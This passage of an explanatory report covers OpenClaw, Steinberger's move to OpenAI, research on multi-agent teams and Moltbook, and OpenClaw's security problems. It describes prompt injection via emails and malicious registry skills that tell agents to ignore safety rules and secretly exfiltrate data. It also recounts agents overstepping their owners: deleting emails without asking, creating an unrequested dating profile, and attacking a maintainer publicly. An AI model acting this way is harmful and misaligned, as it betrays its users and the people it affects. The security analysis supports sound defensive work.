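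European officials don't seem to have answered him directly. The closest thing to a reply is the EU's general position that it wants to move faster on AI without weakening its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, was still defending that position in June, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). Fudan University's *The Global Expansion of Open-Source AI Agents and the EU’s Industrial Dilemma* (2026) found little sign that Europe was moving quickly. Within weeks, more than a dozen large Chinese technology companies had released products compatible with OpenClaw, and several Chinese cities were offering subsidies. Europe had neither a comparable wave of products nor a significant policy response.

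Regulation explains little about Steinberger's choice of OpenAI, though it may well explain why he wouldn't found a company in Europe. He didn't want to found a company anywhere, and the other offer he was considering also came from an American company. He had also built PSPDFKit from Vienna, without outside money for most of its history, and created OpenClaw in Europe, which weakens the complaint about regulation. The Austrian commentator's question about a counter-offer seems more relevant, because Steinberger wanted a laboratory with advanced models and a great deal of computing power, and Europe had few of those.

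Fudan University reported in late March that Steinberger had relocated to San Francisco, but Heath (2026), who had just had lunch with him at OpenAI's headquarters there, wrote in *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next* that he was still technically living in the UK. He was waiting for a US visa, as he had been when he started PSPDFKit.

### What only OpenAI could give him

On the podcast, Steinberger said that the fastest way to reach many people was "teaming up with one of the labs". In his announcement, he wrote that it was "teaming up with OpenAI". The similar wording suggests that most of his argument would have supported Meta's offer as well. He more or less said this when he told Fridman that both companies were amazing and that he couldn't go wrong.

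Safety is the best reason to join a laboratory. An outside developer can add approval settings and sandboxing to work around a model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email, but only the company that trains the model can try to change that tendency. A laboratory's engineers can also design for models due in the coming months, before outsiders can buy access. Meta trains its own models, so it could have offered both advantages, but their usefulness would have depended on how good those models were. Steinberger, who called himself Codex's biggest unpaid advertiser, clearly preferred OpenAI's.

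Meta may have been better placed than OpenAI to reach users like Steinberger's mother. It owns WhatsApp, where he first talked to his own agent and which many people who have never installed a developer's tool already use. OpenAI had ChatGPT, which people already asked for help, but an agent there would still need access to their messages. Steinberger hasn't publicly explained why he chose OpenAI over Meta, and Heath noted in March that he had not addressed the question.

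Steinberger's reasons for choosing OpenAI in particular are mostly about his own working conditions: faster models, a large supply of tokens, the unreleased work he had seen and a coding agent he already liked. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise about tokens. He later claimed, as Cawley reported, to have used $10 million worth in a month, which is at least 500 times what OpenClaw had been costing him. It is hard to imagine donors paying that much, and even a well-funded start-up would have hesitated.

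It is harder to say whether a laboratory was the fastest route. The laboratories had the models throughout 2025, and Steinberger had expected them to build a personal agent, yet he built one first, alone and in an hour. He would presumably answer that a safe product for everybody is harder to build than a prototype for one programmer. But PSPDFKit reached nearly a billion people through other companies' apps while he remained independent of them, and he might have supplied a personal agent in the same way. His strongest reason for ruling this out was still that he didn't want to run a company again, as it would have required.

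OpenAI launched an always-on personal agent, called a dot, on 29 September, seven and a half months after Steinberger announced his move. OpenClaw's contributors had released their simpler version a month earlier. His mother could have tried either, though she would have had to run OpenClaw herself. Steinberger had said in February that he would make it simple only after he had made it safe.

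## Altman's case for many agents working together

Steinberger wanted to build one agent that his mother could use, but Altman forecast an "extremely multi-agent" future in his post about hiring him. In a multi-agent system, several AI agents divide work or deal with one another, for one user or many. Altman didn't argue for the forecast in the post, but he has given parts of an argument in interviews.

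In October 2025, Altman imagined "your AI agent and my AI agent" working things out and escalating to their owners, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said OpenAI was "very far" from having this. In early February 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported that he called Moltbook a likely fad but thought the technology behind its bots offered a glimpse of the future. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sees "proactive AI" as the next big phase* describes a later talk in which he laid out a progression from chat models to agents such as Codex, and then to AI that runs constantly in the background.

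*Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) is a longer interview, published in late October. In it, Altman connected large swarms of agents with test-time compute, the computing a model uses while it works rather than during training. He also expected personal agents to replace web forms and mobile apps, so that businesses would have to adapt. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this, because it sells tokens and swarms use a great many of them. He may still be right, but that interest is a reason to look at what teams of agents achieve.

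### Three meanings of "multi-agent"

Altman's phrase could refer to at least three arrangements, and the flight check-in would work differently in each. Evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

| Arrangement | How the check-in might work | OpenAI's progress |
|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator with helpers, for one user | The traveller's agent has helpers compare seats, check passport rules and look up trains to the airport, then combines their answers | In use |
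| Several standing agents for one user | A travel agent watches for check-in to open, while a separate agent handles work mail | Promised in September 2026 |
| Agents of different people or firms | The traveller's agent asks the airline's agent for an aisle seat, and nobody fills in a form | Proposed |

An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and collects the results. OpenAI has gone furthest with this arrangement. Its personal agents, called dots, can delegate parts of a job, and programmers run many copies of Codex at once. When dots launched, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that users would soon be able to control more than one of these standing agents.

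Agents that deal with strangers' agents are much further off. Messina's *OpenAI is working on "an AI agent social network"* relays an interview by Heath in which Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, wondered how personal agents might help people manage their relationships and said, "We haven't cracked what that will look like". An airline's agent would need a way to verify whose agent it was talking to (the OpenClaw Foundation's councils are working on agent identity), and somebody would have to decide what an agent may promise on its owner's behalf.

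Altman's remark about open source makes the most sense for this last arrangement. One company can build an orchestrator and all its helpers, but it can't expect every airline, employer and relative to use its agents.

### How a team of agents does a job

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of agents working alone and in teams. In one financial task, a single agent searched for news about a merger, then for company filings, and then spent five more turns following leads one at a time without researching broadly enough. In the team version, one helper researched news and regulation, another examined the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the business. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

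The split worked because one helper can read the filings without waiting for another to read the news. Building a wall in Minecraft can't be split into independent parts like this. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and had a second check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent, which crafted the wall, did necessary work.

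After splitting a task, the orchestrator has to pass on the context, because a helper typically has only the information the orchestrator sends. If the orchestrator leaves out the preference for an aisle seat, the helper may choose a window seat. Summer Yue's agent lost an instruction in much the same way, when a summary left out her request that it ask before deleting emails.

The helpers can then work in parallel. If their jobs take four, five and six minutes, all three are done in six minutes, while one agent would need 15. The orchestrator's planning and merging reduce the time saved.

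Splitting the work can even save tokens. The agent in the earlier example, which started with 10,000 tokens and added 1,000 at each step, read 390,000 tokens over 20 steps. Four helpers that take five steps each read 60,000 tokens apiece, or 240,000 in all. If the orchestrator reads another 24,000, the total is 264,000, about a third less than the single agent read. But if each helper needs two extra steps to find information another helper has already found, the total rises to 388,000, which wipes out nearly all of the saving.

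The orchestrator should check the helpers' results before merging them, because helpers may contradict each other or make the same mistake. An orchestrator that just pastes their answers together will keep every error.

### How much checking helps

Suppose an errand has ten steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the errand, the agent will complete only about 60 per cent of such errands (0.95 to the tenth power).

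Now add a checker that catches a share *c* of the mistakes and has the agent redo the step once. With *p* as the chance of getting a step right, the new chance is:

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *p*

| Mistakes the checker catches | Success at each step | Success over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 60% |
| One in five | 96.0% | 66% |
| Four in five | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.8% | 98% |

A checker is therefore more useful the more independent it is. A second copy of the same model, reading the same misleading web page, may well make the same mistake, whereas the airline's boarding pass is a separate source.

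This calculation assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. If it sends back one correct step in ten, the 89 per cent falls to about 84, even if the agent redoes the step as reliably as usual. A persuasive but mistaken checker can do more harm. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 371 school-level maths problems on which several agents discussed an answer. The discussion corrected six wrong answers but made 36 right ones wrong. In one example, agents kept the correct answer in their replies, but the system lost it before the final output.

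### What the experiments found

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and the same total number of steps. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others they reported to an orchestrator, debated among themselves, or both. The table gives average success rates, and some of the worst-team figures are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

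| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Teams clearly outperformed single agents only on financial analysis. On average across everything, teams did 0.3 per cent worse, but results varied widely. Teams whose agents worked separately used 58 per cent more tokens than a single agent, those with an orchestrator used 285 per cent more, and those that combined an orchestrator with discussion used 515 per cent more.

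Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to worsen results once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, with the office tasks a small exception. Their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in results, although it picked the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences there mean little.

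Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, but the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

Fu and colleagues tested six published team designs on ten sets of problems, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The single agent solved 76.7 per cent. One team design, EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions while working, solved 79.7 per cent and used 1.27 times as many tokens as the single agent. The other five did worse than the single agent. Among them, ChatEval used the most tokens, 4.34 times as many as the single agent. It was far better than the single agent at following precise formatting instructions (85 per cent against 63) but far worse at competition maths (4 per cent against 49).

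The ranking changed on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that are closer to a personal agent's work because they involve searching the web, opening files and using tools. An orchestrator design called Jarvis solved 77 tasks to the single agent's 62 and used 28 per cent fewer tokens. EvoAgent solved fewer tasks than the single agent and used more than three times as many tokens. Jarvis's lead is the most encouraging result here for Altman's view, although the test was run only once and the "single" agent could already call on a search helper.

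### The objection that one agent is enough

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported gains from teams come from the extra computing they use. They support this with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team's agents write from *C* and pass along. Then:

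*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

Here *I* measures how much we learn about one thing by knowing another. Messages can lose information from the original material but can't add any, so an agent that reads only the messages can't, in principle, do better than one that reads everything.

They then tested single agents and five kinds of team, using Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models, on questions that required connecting several facts. Each had the same budget of "thinking" tokens, the text a model produces while reasoning towards an answer. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens it averaged 39.0 per cent, against 38.0 for agents that debated and 37.6 for agents that worked in sequence. Teams did better at 100 tokens, but that was too few for either to reason usefully. Gemini 2.5 Pro's teams also scored higher on one set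 of questions at 500 tokens, possibly because Google's budget setting didn't hold them to equal amounts of thinking.

This measures what another agent adds for the same money, which seems the right test for one user's errands. But the theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, and real models lose track of details in long or cluttered text. Tran and Kiela accept that a well-designed team can match or beat a single agent in those conditions. A personal agent will often face them when it searches months of mail and notes.

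The theorem also doesn't account for time, which may matter more to the user than tokens. In a task such as the merger, the helpers fetch new documents, so their messages contain information that wasn't in the original material. A single agent could eventually fetch the same documents, but only one after another, and it would have to keep them all in its context.

All three experiments used models from 2025, and better models could make extra agents more or less useful. If the 45 per cent ceiling holds, extra agents will help less on any given task as single agents improve. But people also give better models longer jobs, which have more parts to divide and more chances for an early mistake to spread.

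Neither the theorem nor the experiments count against agents that belong to different people. The traveller's agent can't read the airline's seating system, and the airline shouldn't be able to read the traveller's mail. No single agent has access to everything in *C*, so the two sides have to exchange messages however capable their models are.

### Steinberger's $10 million month

Steinberger's work is an extreme case of one team using many agents. In May 2026 he posted a screenshot showing that he had used $1,305,088.81 worth of OpenAI's models in 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reports that the bill covered 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests from about 100 copies of Codex, which three people ran to develop OpenClaw. The copies worked simultaneously, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly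 OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, and OpenAI paid the bill.

That comes to about 79,000 tokens per request, probably mostly text that the model had to reread, and roughly 84,000 requests per person per day, or almost one every second around the clock. Nobody can supervise work at that rate by reading it, which helps explain why Steinberger has said that his limit is now attention.

By October he was claiming $10 million in a month, nearly eight times as much. At May's average price, that would buy about 4.6 trillion tokens, though he may have been using models with different prices. 金融界's *OpenClaw小龙虾之父谈AI智能体* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he gave the figure on stage at a San Francisco conference held by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. When the audience seemed surprised, he added that not all of the tokens produced anything of value. Cloudflare's technology chief,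 Dane Knecht, pointed out that few people in the room had Steinberger's almost unlimited budget.

He gave the October figure himself, without a breakdown like the one he posted in May. It is presumably based on the prices customers pay, which may be quite different from OpenAI's cost of running its models. Even so, the two figures show that a developer runs more agents when tokens are practically free to him, including some that achieve nothing.

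This approach suits software unusually well because agents can work on separate changes, and automated tests can catch many of their mistakes without human review. The 16,000 pull requests in OpenClaw 2.0 suggest that such a team can produce a lot, but Steinberger didn't compare it with a team of ten agents or with a single agent. An ordinary user's errands don't come with automated tests. If 100 agents each asked for approval once an hour, their owner would get a request every 36 seconds on average, and would probably start approving them without reading them.

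### Moltbook and other people's agents

Steinberger's agents all worked for the same three people. Moltbook, the social network for agents, offered an early look at what happens when one person's agents meet another's. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents. It also describes a society with no human users in the loop, a description that is hard to accept.

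*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 per account. People could also post directly under an agent's name. Li used the timing of posts to try to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Agents running on OpenClaw's heartbeat woke at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so posts at irregular times suggested that a person had intervened.

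For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 meant the agent posted regularly, and one above 1.0 meant it posted irregularly. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. None of the six viral episodes Li traced, which included a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

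The 15.3 per cent figure is probably too low, because an agent can wake on schedule without posting. If it posts at random on a share *q* of its wake-ups, Li's ratio is √(1 − *q*), so it scores below 0.5 only if it posts more than three-quarters of the time. An agent that posts on a quarter of its wake-ups scores 0.87 and falls in the middle group, even with no human involved. Moltbook was also offline for 44 hours during the period, which could push even a regular agent above 1.0 if that gap were counted.

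The outage gives Li's method some independent support. It forced owners to log their agents in again, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But promotional language and other supposed signs of human involvement didn't match the timing at all. Li treats these as separate kinds of influence, but one of the measures may instead be poor at detecting influence.

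Even when an agent acts at regular intervals, its owner may have chosen its subjects. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that shape an agent's beliefs, style and topics, and compares the result to a programmable persona. For example, an owner can write "promote this cryptocurrency" once and then leave the agent alone for weeks.

The conversations on Moltbook were shallow. Li found that 93.8 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents returned one another's attention 23 times less often than people do on human social networks. Four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments until Moltbook intervened. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, also found shallow exchanges and a lot of repeated text.

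This is weak evidence against Altman's vision, because the agents on Moltbook mostly had nothing to agree on. A traveller's agent and an airline's agent would have a reason to keep talking until they agreed on a seat. But even that simple task takes a request, an offer and an acceptance, and few conversations on Moltbook lasted that long.

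## The security case against agents with broad access

The agents on Moltbook read strangers' posts, and some could also open their owners' mail or run commands on their owners' computers. Security specialists object to this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world, which the security company Sophos and others call the "lethal trifecta".

Checking in for a flight involves all three. While searching the user's mailbox for the booking, the agent may come across an email containing instructions that an attacker wrote for it. The agent already has the permissions it would need to send the attacker the booking, or the rest of the mailbox.

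Removing any one of the three would block this kind of theft. An agent with no private data has nothing to leak, and one that reads only its user's words never sees the hostile email. An agent with no outside connection can't send anything to a thief, though it could still delete files. But this argument is hard to answer because the check-in needs all three, and an attacker wants the same permissions that make a personal agent useful.

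The critics mostly accepted that OpenClaw was useful. Cisco AI security researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler called its capabilities "groundbreaking" and its security "an absolute nightmare". Ben Seri, a co-founder of Zafran Security, told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's only rule "is that it has no rules". Trend Micro argued that the risks are inherent in this kind of assistant and not only OpenClaw's fault.

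According to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, OpenClaw needs passwords, API keys, browser history and cookies to work as designed. The company also points to OpenClaw's long-term memory, which gives an attacker more time. If a hostile instruction gets into that memory, the agent may read it again long after the user has deleted the email it came from.

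### Prompt injection

Attackers usually turn an agent against its user through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads so that the model treats them as the user's. A conventional mail program can display an order to delete everything without deleting anything, because it keeps its own instructions separate from the data it handles. A language model processes both in the same stream of text, so it has to infer which parts to follow and sometimes gets this wrong.

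*Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw, describes three kinds of attack. In the first, an attacker writes to the agent directly. In the second, an attacker plants instructions in a document that the agent will read later, perhaps because its user asks for a summary. This kind is especially dangerous because the attacker never has to contact the agent. In the third, an attacker who already has access to the computer changes its settings so that a harmless command does something harmful.

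OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* acknowledges that restricting who can message the agent isn't enough. OpenClaw puts markers around outside text to label it as untrusted. It also removes certain character sequences that some locally run models would mistake for the start of a new message. The markers probably help, but the model still reads the text between them.

### What a 1 per cent success rate means

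OpenClaw cites a public contest in 2026 in which people made 272,000 attacks on agents in 41 scenarios. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time.

That sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

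1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The same calculation for the other models in the contest gives very different results:

| Model | Success per attack | At least one success in 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | over 99.9% |

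The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred copies of the same email wouldn't be, because a model that ignores the first copy will probably ignore the others. But an attacker who learns from each failure could succeed more often than the formula predicts. OpenClaw also acknowledges this, citing published success rates above 80 per cent against the best defences once attackers adapt to them. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

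An attacker can also spread the attempts across many people. One hostile email to each of 10,000 agents, at a 1 per cent success rate, would compromise about 100 of them. We can't tell from the contest how many such emails an ordinary user's agent receives. Someone whose agent reads only mail from their children's school faces much less risk than someone whose agent reads everything.

Researchers who attacked OpenClaw itself reported far worse results. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a study of 47 attack scenarios in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17 per cent. The protections were weakest against indirect prompt injection and attempts to escape the sandbox. The guide also describes attacks that persist beyond a single exchange, which succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time, even against models that had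 strongly resisted one-off injections.

The 17 per cent is compatible with the contest's 1 per cent. The contest averaged a huge number of attempts by members of the public and defined success strictly, whereas the researchers chose scenarios to probe for weaknesses. For an ordinary user, the contest is probably the better guide to the risk from a stray hostile email, and the academic results are a better guide to what a skilled attacker could do.

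### Malicious skills

An attacker can get hostile instructions into an agent by having its owner install them, without waiting for the agent to open an email. In January, Chang and colleagues tested a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" from OpenClaw's public registry, running it in OpenClaw and examining it with a scanner they had built. The scanner reported nine problems, two critical and five of high severity.

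One critical problem was that the skill told the agent to silently send data to a server the skill's author controlled. The other was a prompt injection that told the agent to ignore its safety guidelines and run the command without asking. Somebody had also inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the registry, so even a cautious user who relied on popularity would have chosen malware.

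Chang and colleagues concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively". They tested one skill, which shows that OpenClaw would run a malicious skill but not how common such skills were. They also announced their scanner in the same post. One reader asked his own agent about the post and shared its reply, which called the criticism mostly fair but noted that Cisco sells AI security tools.

Other researchers soon found that malicious skills were widespread. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) credits Koi Security with the first large count, of 341 in February. According to Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, the number passed 800 that month, roughly 20 per cent of the registry. The campaign, known as ClawHavoc, mainly targeted a file that every skill could read, where OpenClaw kept its users' API keys as plain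 text.

Broader surveys give higher percentages, but they count any skill with a vulnerability. *Trojan's Whisper* (2026) cites an analysis of 31,132 agent skills, 26.1 per cent of which had at least one. eSecurity Planet's *Over 41% of Popular OpenClaw Skills Found to Contain Security Vulnerabilities* reports an audit of widely used skills. A vulnerability may just be careless design that an attacker could exploit, whereas the ClawHavoc skills were built to steal.

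Scanning has not solved this problem. After the registry was cleaned in February, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported new malicious skills in late June, including two that stole information from Macs. The guide for non-technical users cites a test in which scanners that looked for known signatures, or only analysed the meaning of the text, missed up to 89 per cent of malicious skills. Such scanners can miss a skill that states its harmful purpose in ordinary English or spreads it over several files that look innocent separately. The researchers also ran each skill in a sandbox to see what it did, but that covers only the version they tested, and an author can change a skill later.

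### Gateways on the open internet

Some owners exposed their agents without installing anything malicious. Jamieson O'Reilly, of the security firm Dvuln, searched for OpenClaw control panels with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. HackingPassion reports that he found more than 1,800 within seconds. Eight let anyone run commands without logging in, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were somewhere in between. The panels were exposed partly because OpenClaw automatically trusted any connection that appeared to come from the same computer.

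A later scan by SecurityScorecard found many more exposed installations. HackerNoobTips reports that there were 40,214 in 76 countries and that 63 per cent of them were vulnerable. An attacker could have run programs remotely on 12,812, just under a third of the total. HackerNoobTips also describes an early flaw that let an attacker take over a user's machine within seconds of the user clicking a link. The sandbox would not have helped, because the attacker could switch it off through the same interface.

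The scans suggest that most owners did not leave their installations exposed. eSecurity Planet puts the number of deployed OpenClaw agents at more than 2.2 million. If that is roughly right, less than 2 per cent were exposed, and some of those were presumably tests that their owners had forgotten. But a stranger could still take over 12,812 computers, which is a serious problem, and their owners may not have known.

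### When nobody attacks

An agent with broad access can cause trouble without an attacker, as Summer Yue found when hers began deleting emails. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up an OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and connect to agent platforms such as Moltbook. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and was screening potential matches. He had not explicitly asked it to do this and said the profile didn't represent him authentically.

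It is hard to say that the agent disobeyed him, since he had asked it to explore. A permission setting might not have helped, because joining a new website was the kind of thing he had set it up to do. The news agency AFP also looked at prominent MoltMatch profiles and found one that used a Malaysian model's photographs without her consent, a harm that can happen to people who don't use agents.

Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the popular charting program matplotlib, had a similar experience in February. He closed a proposed change that had clearly come from an AI, and the account that proposed it then posted a link to an article accusing him of "prejudice". Willison thought the account was running on OpenClaw and acting with considerable autonomy. As on Moltbook, it is hard to rule out some encouragement from the owner. OpenClaw's approval settings and sandbox are meant to protect the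 person who runs the agent, and they do much less to protect the people it writes about.

### Warnings and restrictions

In January, one of OpenClaw's own maintainers, known as Shadow, warned users on Discord that if they couldn't understand how to run a command line, the project was "far too dangerous" for them to use safely. That excludes most of the people for whom Steinberger wanted to build an agent.

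Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the dangers to Fortune as "pretty classic" permissions problems, in which people give a program more authority than they realise and attackers take advantage. People who regularly use a command line are more likely to notice when a program has too much authority, but even they may not check what every skill can access.

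In March, the Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at government agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, including on office computers. They were worried about data leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and energy use. Around the same time, several Chinese cities were offering subsidies for OpenClaw businesses. The two policies can be reconciled, because a bank's agent could expose thousands of customers who never chose to use it. The restrictions applied to institutions, so they don't show whether the authorities thought OpenClaw was safe enough for individuals.

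### The maintainers' reply

The project responded quickly. By mid-February, according to the security blog jcmunera.pages.dev, it had patched more than 40 vulnerabilities and recruited O'Reilly, one of its first critics, as an adviser. It had also arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to scan skills in the registry. Fort's *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* reported that his company's AI system had found, disclosed and fixed 15 more vulnerabilities in a couple of weeks. Fort wrote that millions of people were running OpenClaw but very few were auditing it.

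Steinberger answered the critics in a post on OpenClaw's website. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 security reports, about 12 a day. It published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it rejected 95, or 87 per cent. Steinberger complained that some people had reported the agent's ability to run commands as a vulnerability.

He has a good case about the volume of bad reports, and triage on that scale must have taken time away from fixes. But 535 published advisories in less than four months is almost five a day. The totals also leave out much of what worries the critics. Under OpenClaw's security policy, a prompt injection does not count as a vulnerability unless it gets past a permission check, a login or a sandbox. If a hostile email causes the agent to forward messages it already has permission to forward, the policy treats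 this as a need for better guardrails. That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but it means a fall in their number is weak evidence of progress against prompt injection.

Steinberger also objected to *Agents of Chaos*, a widely reported study in which 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He said that the researchers had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad access to the shell and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". He seems right about the guardrails, which the paper has since acknowledged were off. His complaint about the sandbox is weaker, because OpenClaw's *Configuration — agent sandboxing* lists "off" as the default, so a new user wouldn't have one either.

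Steinberger's main defence was that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, so people who share an agent with someone they don't trust are also sharing its tools. This answers the critics who tested shared agents, but it doesn't address the risk from email, because an agent with one trusted owner can still read messages from thousands of people its owner has never met.

Later repairs fixed faulty logins, ways around the sandbox and mistakes in how the agent obtained approval. Steinberger's team moved features out of the core program and into plugins, which leaves less code for an attacker to exploit. Users can now replace a stored password or key with a reference to it, which keeps the secret out of prompts and logs. In one month the team also closed more than 700 moderation cases on the registry, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic scanner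 had wrongly flagged. A stricter scanner would presumably catch more malware but also produce more of these appeals.

The most promising advice in OpenClaw's documentation is to split the work between two agents. One reads untrusted mail, has either no tools or read-only tools, and passes a summary to the main agent. This breaks up the lethal trifecta because the agent that reads the mail can't act on it, while the main agent can still complete the task. A hostile instruction could still survive in the summary, however, and the owner has to set up the agents carefully because OpenClaw lets every agent message every other one by default. Nvidia's OpenShell, on which Cisco built a security tool called DefenseClaw, instead tries to impose limits from outside the agent on what it can do.

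### Security in OpenClaw 2.0

The Register reviewed OpenClaw 2.0 the day after its release under the headline "OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire". Its main complaints were that OpenClaw didn't encrypt the passwords and keys in its Secret Store when it saved them to disk, that the sandbox was off by default, and that the controls for shared sessions didn't separate users at the network or file system level.

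OpenClaw's developers had been open about the third problem, writing that the sharing controls are not a security boundary, as Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* notes. Help Net Security also found that the browser app saves part of the user's conversation history unencrypted, which matters on a shared computer. But it reported one clear improvement, a new installer that stops before making any changes if a network installation would leave OpenClaw accessible without a login. This makes a new user less likely to repeat the mistake O'Reilly had found in January.

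Encrypting the stored secrets would be worth doing because it would help if someone stole the computer's disk or copied a backup, but it would not protect against the attacks that have caused the most concern. A running agent still has to use the passwords, and a hostile email may be able to make it misuse them. Auth0, which sells login software, argues that encryption is the wrong remedy and that agents should receive delegated access instead. For the flight, this might mean permission to read one airline's emails for a day, without the password to the whole mailbox.

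According to documentation from before 2.0, OpenClaw still accepted secrets in plain text, and an agent could read any that were in a file it could open. References were optional for each secret, and users had to move every supported secret and remove the old copies to get full protection. It is unclear whether the project has begun encrypting the Secret Store since The Register's review.

The security firm Trail of Bits has also audited the code, under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of OpenClaw's announcement of 21 September, lists 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. Some arose because OpenClaw lost track of permissions during multi-step requests. The auditors also highlighted long-running agents, which need to lose access as soon as the owner revokes it, even mid-task.

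The maintainers fixed all the flaws that needed action, but The Register had reviewed version 2.0, which already included those fixes. The audit dealt with errors in the code, while The Register mostly objected to OpenClaw's default behavior.

The sandbox has remained optional, and OpenClaw's configuration guide still gave "off" as the default after the release of 2.0. One reason may be that the standard sandbox runs on Docker, a separate program for isolating software, which many newcomers won't have installed. A sandbox also interferes with tasks that need the user's own files and apps.

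In October, Parvez Mohammed tested OpenClaw 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small local model. According to ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), the agent could read, change and delete files outside its workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. This was one informal test, and a larger model might have refused more often. OpenClaw's built-in security check had already flagged the installation as a critical risk because the agent had web access and its sandbox was off.

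## Nvidia's case for open agent software in every company

A month after Steinberger joined OpenAI, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that every company needs a plan for using such agents. According to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his keynote at GTC, the company's developer conference, he then warned, as the security critics had, that an agent inside a company's network can reach sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world. "Obviously this can't possibly be allowed," he said, before presenting Nvidia's way of making agents safe.

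Huang's list differs from the critics' "lethal trifecta" in one item. It includes running code instead of untrusted content, such as a stranger's email. Nvidia's software is also much better at limiting what an agent can run and contact than at dealing with what it reads.

### "The new computer"

"Every company in the world today needs to have an OpenClaw strategy," Huang said, as quoted in iTiger's *Artificial Intelligencer-Jensen Huang wants every company to have an OpenClaw plan*. He added, "This is the new computer."

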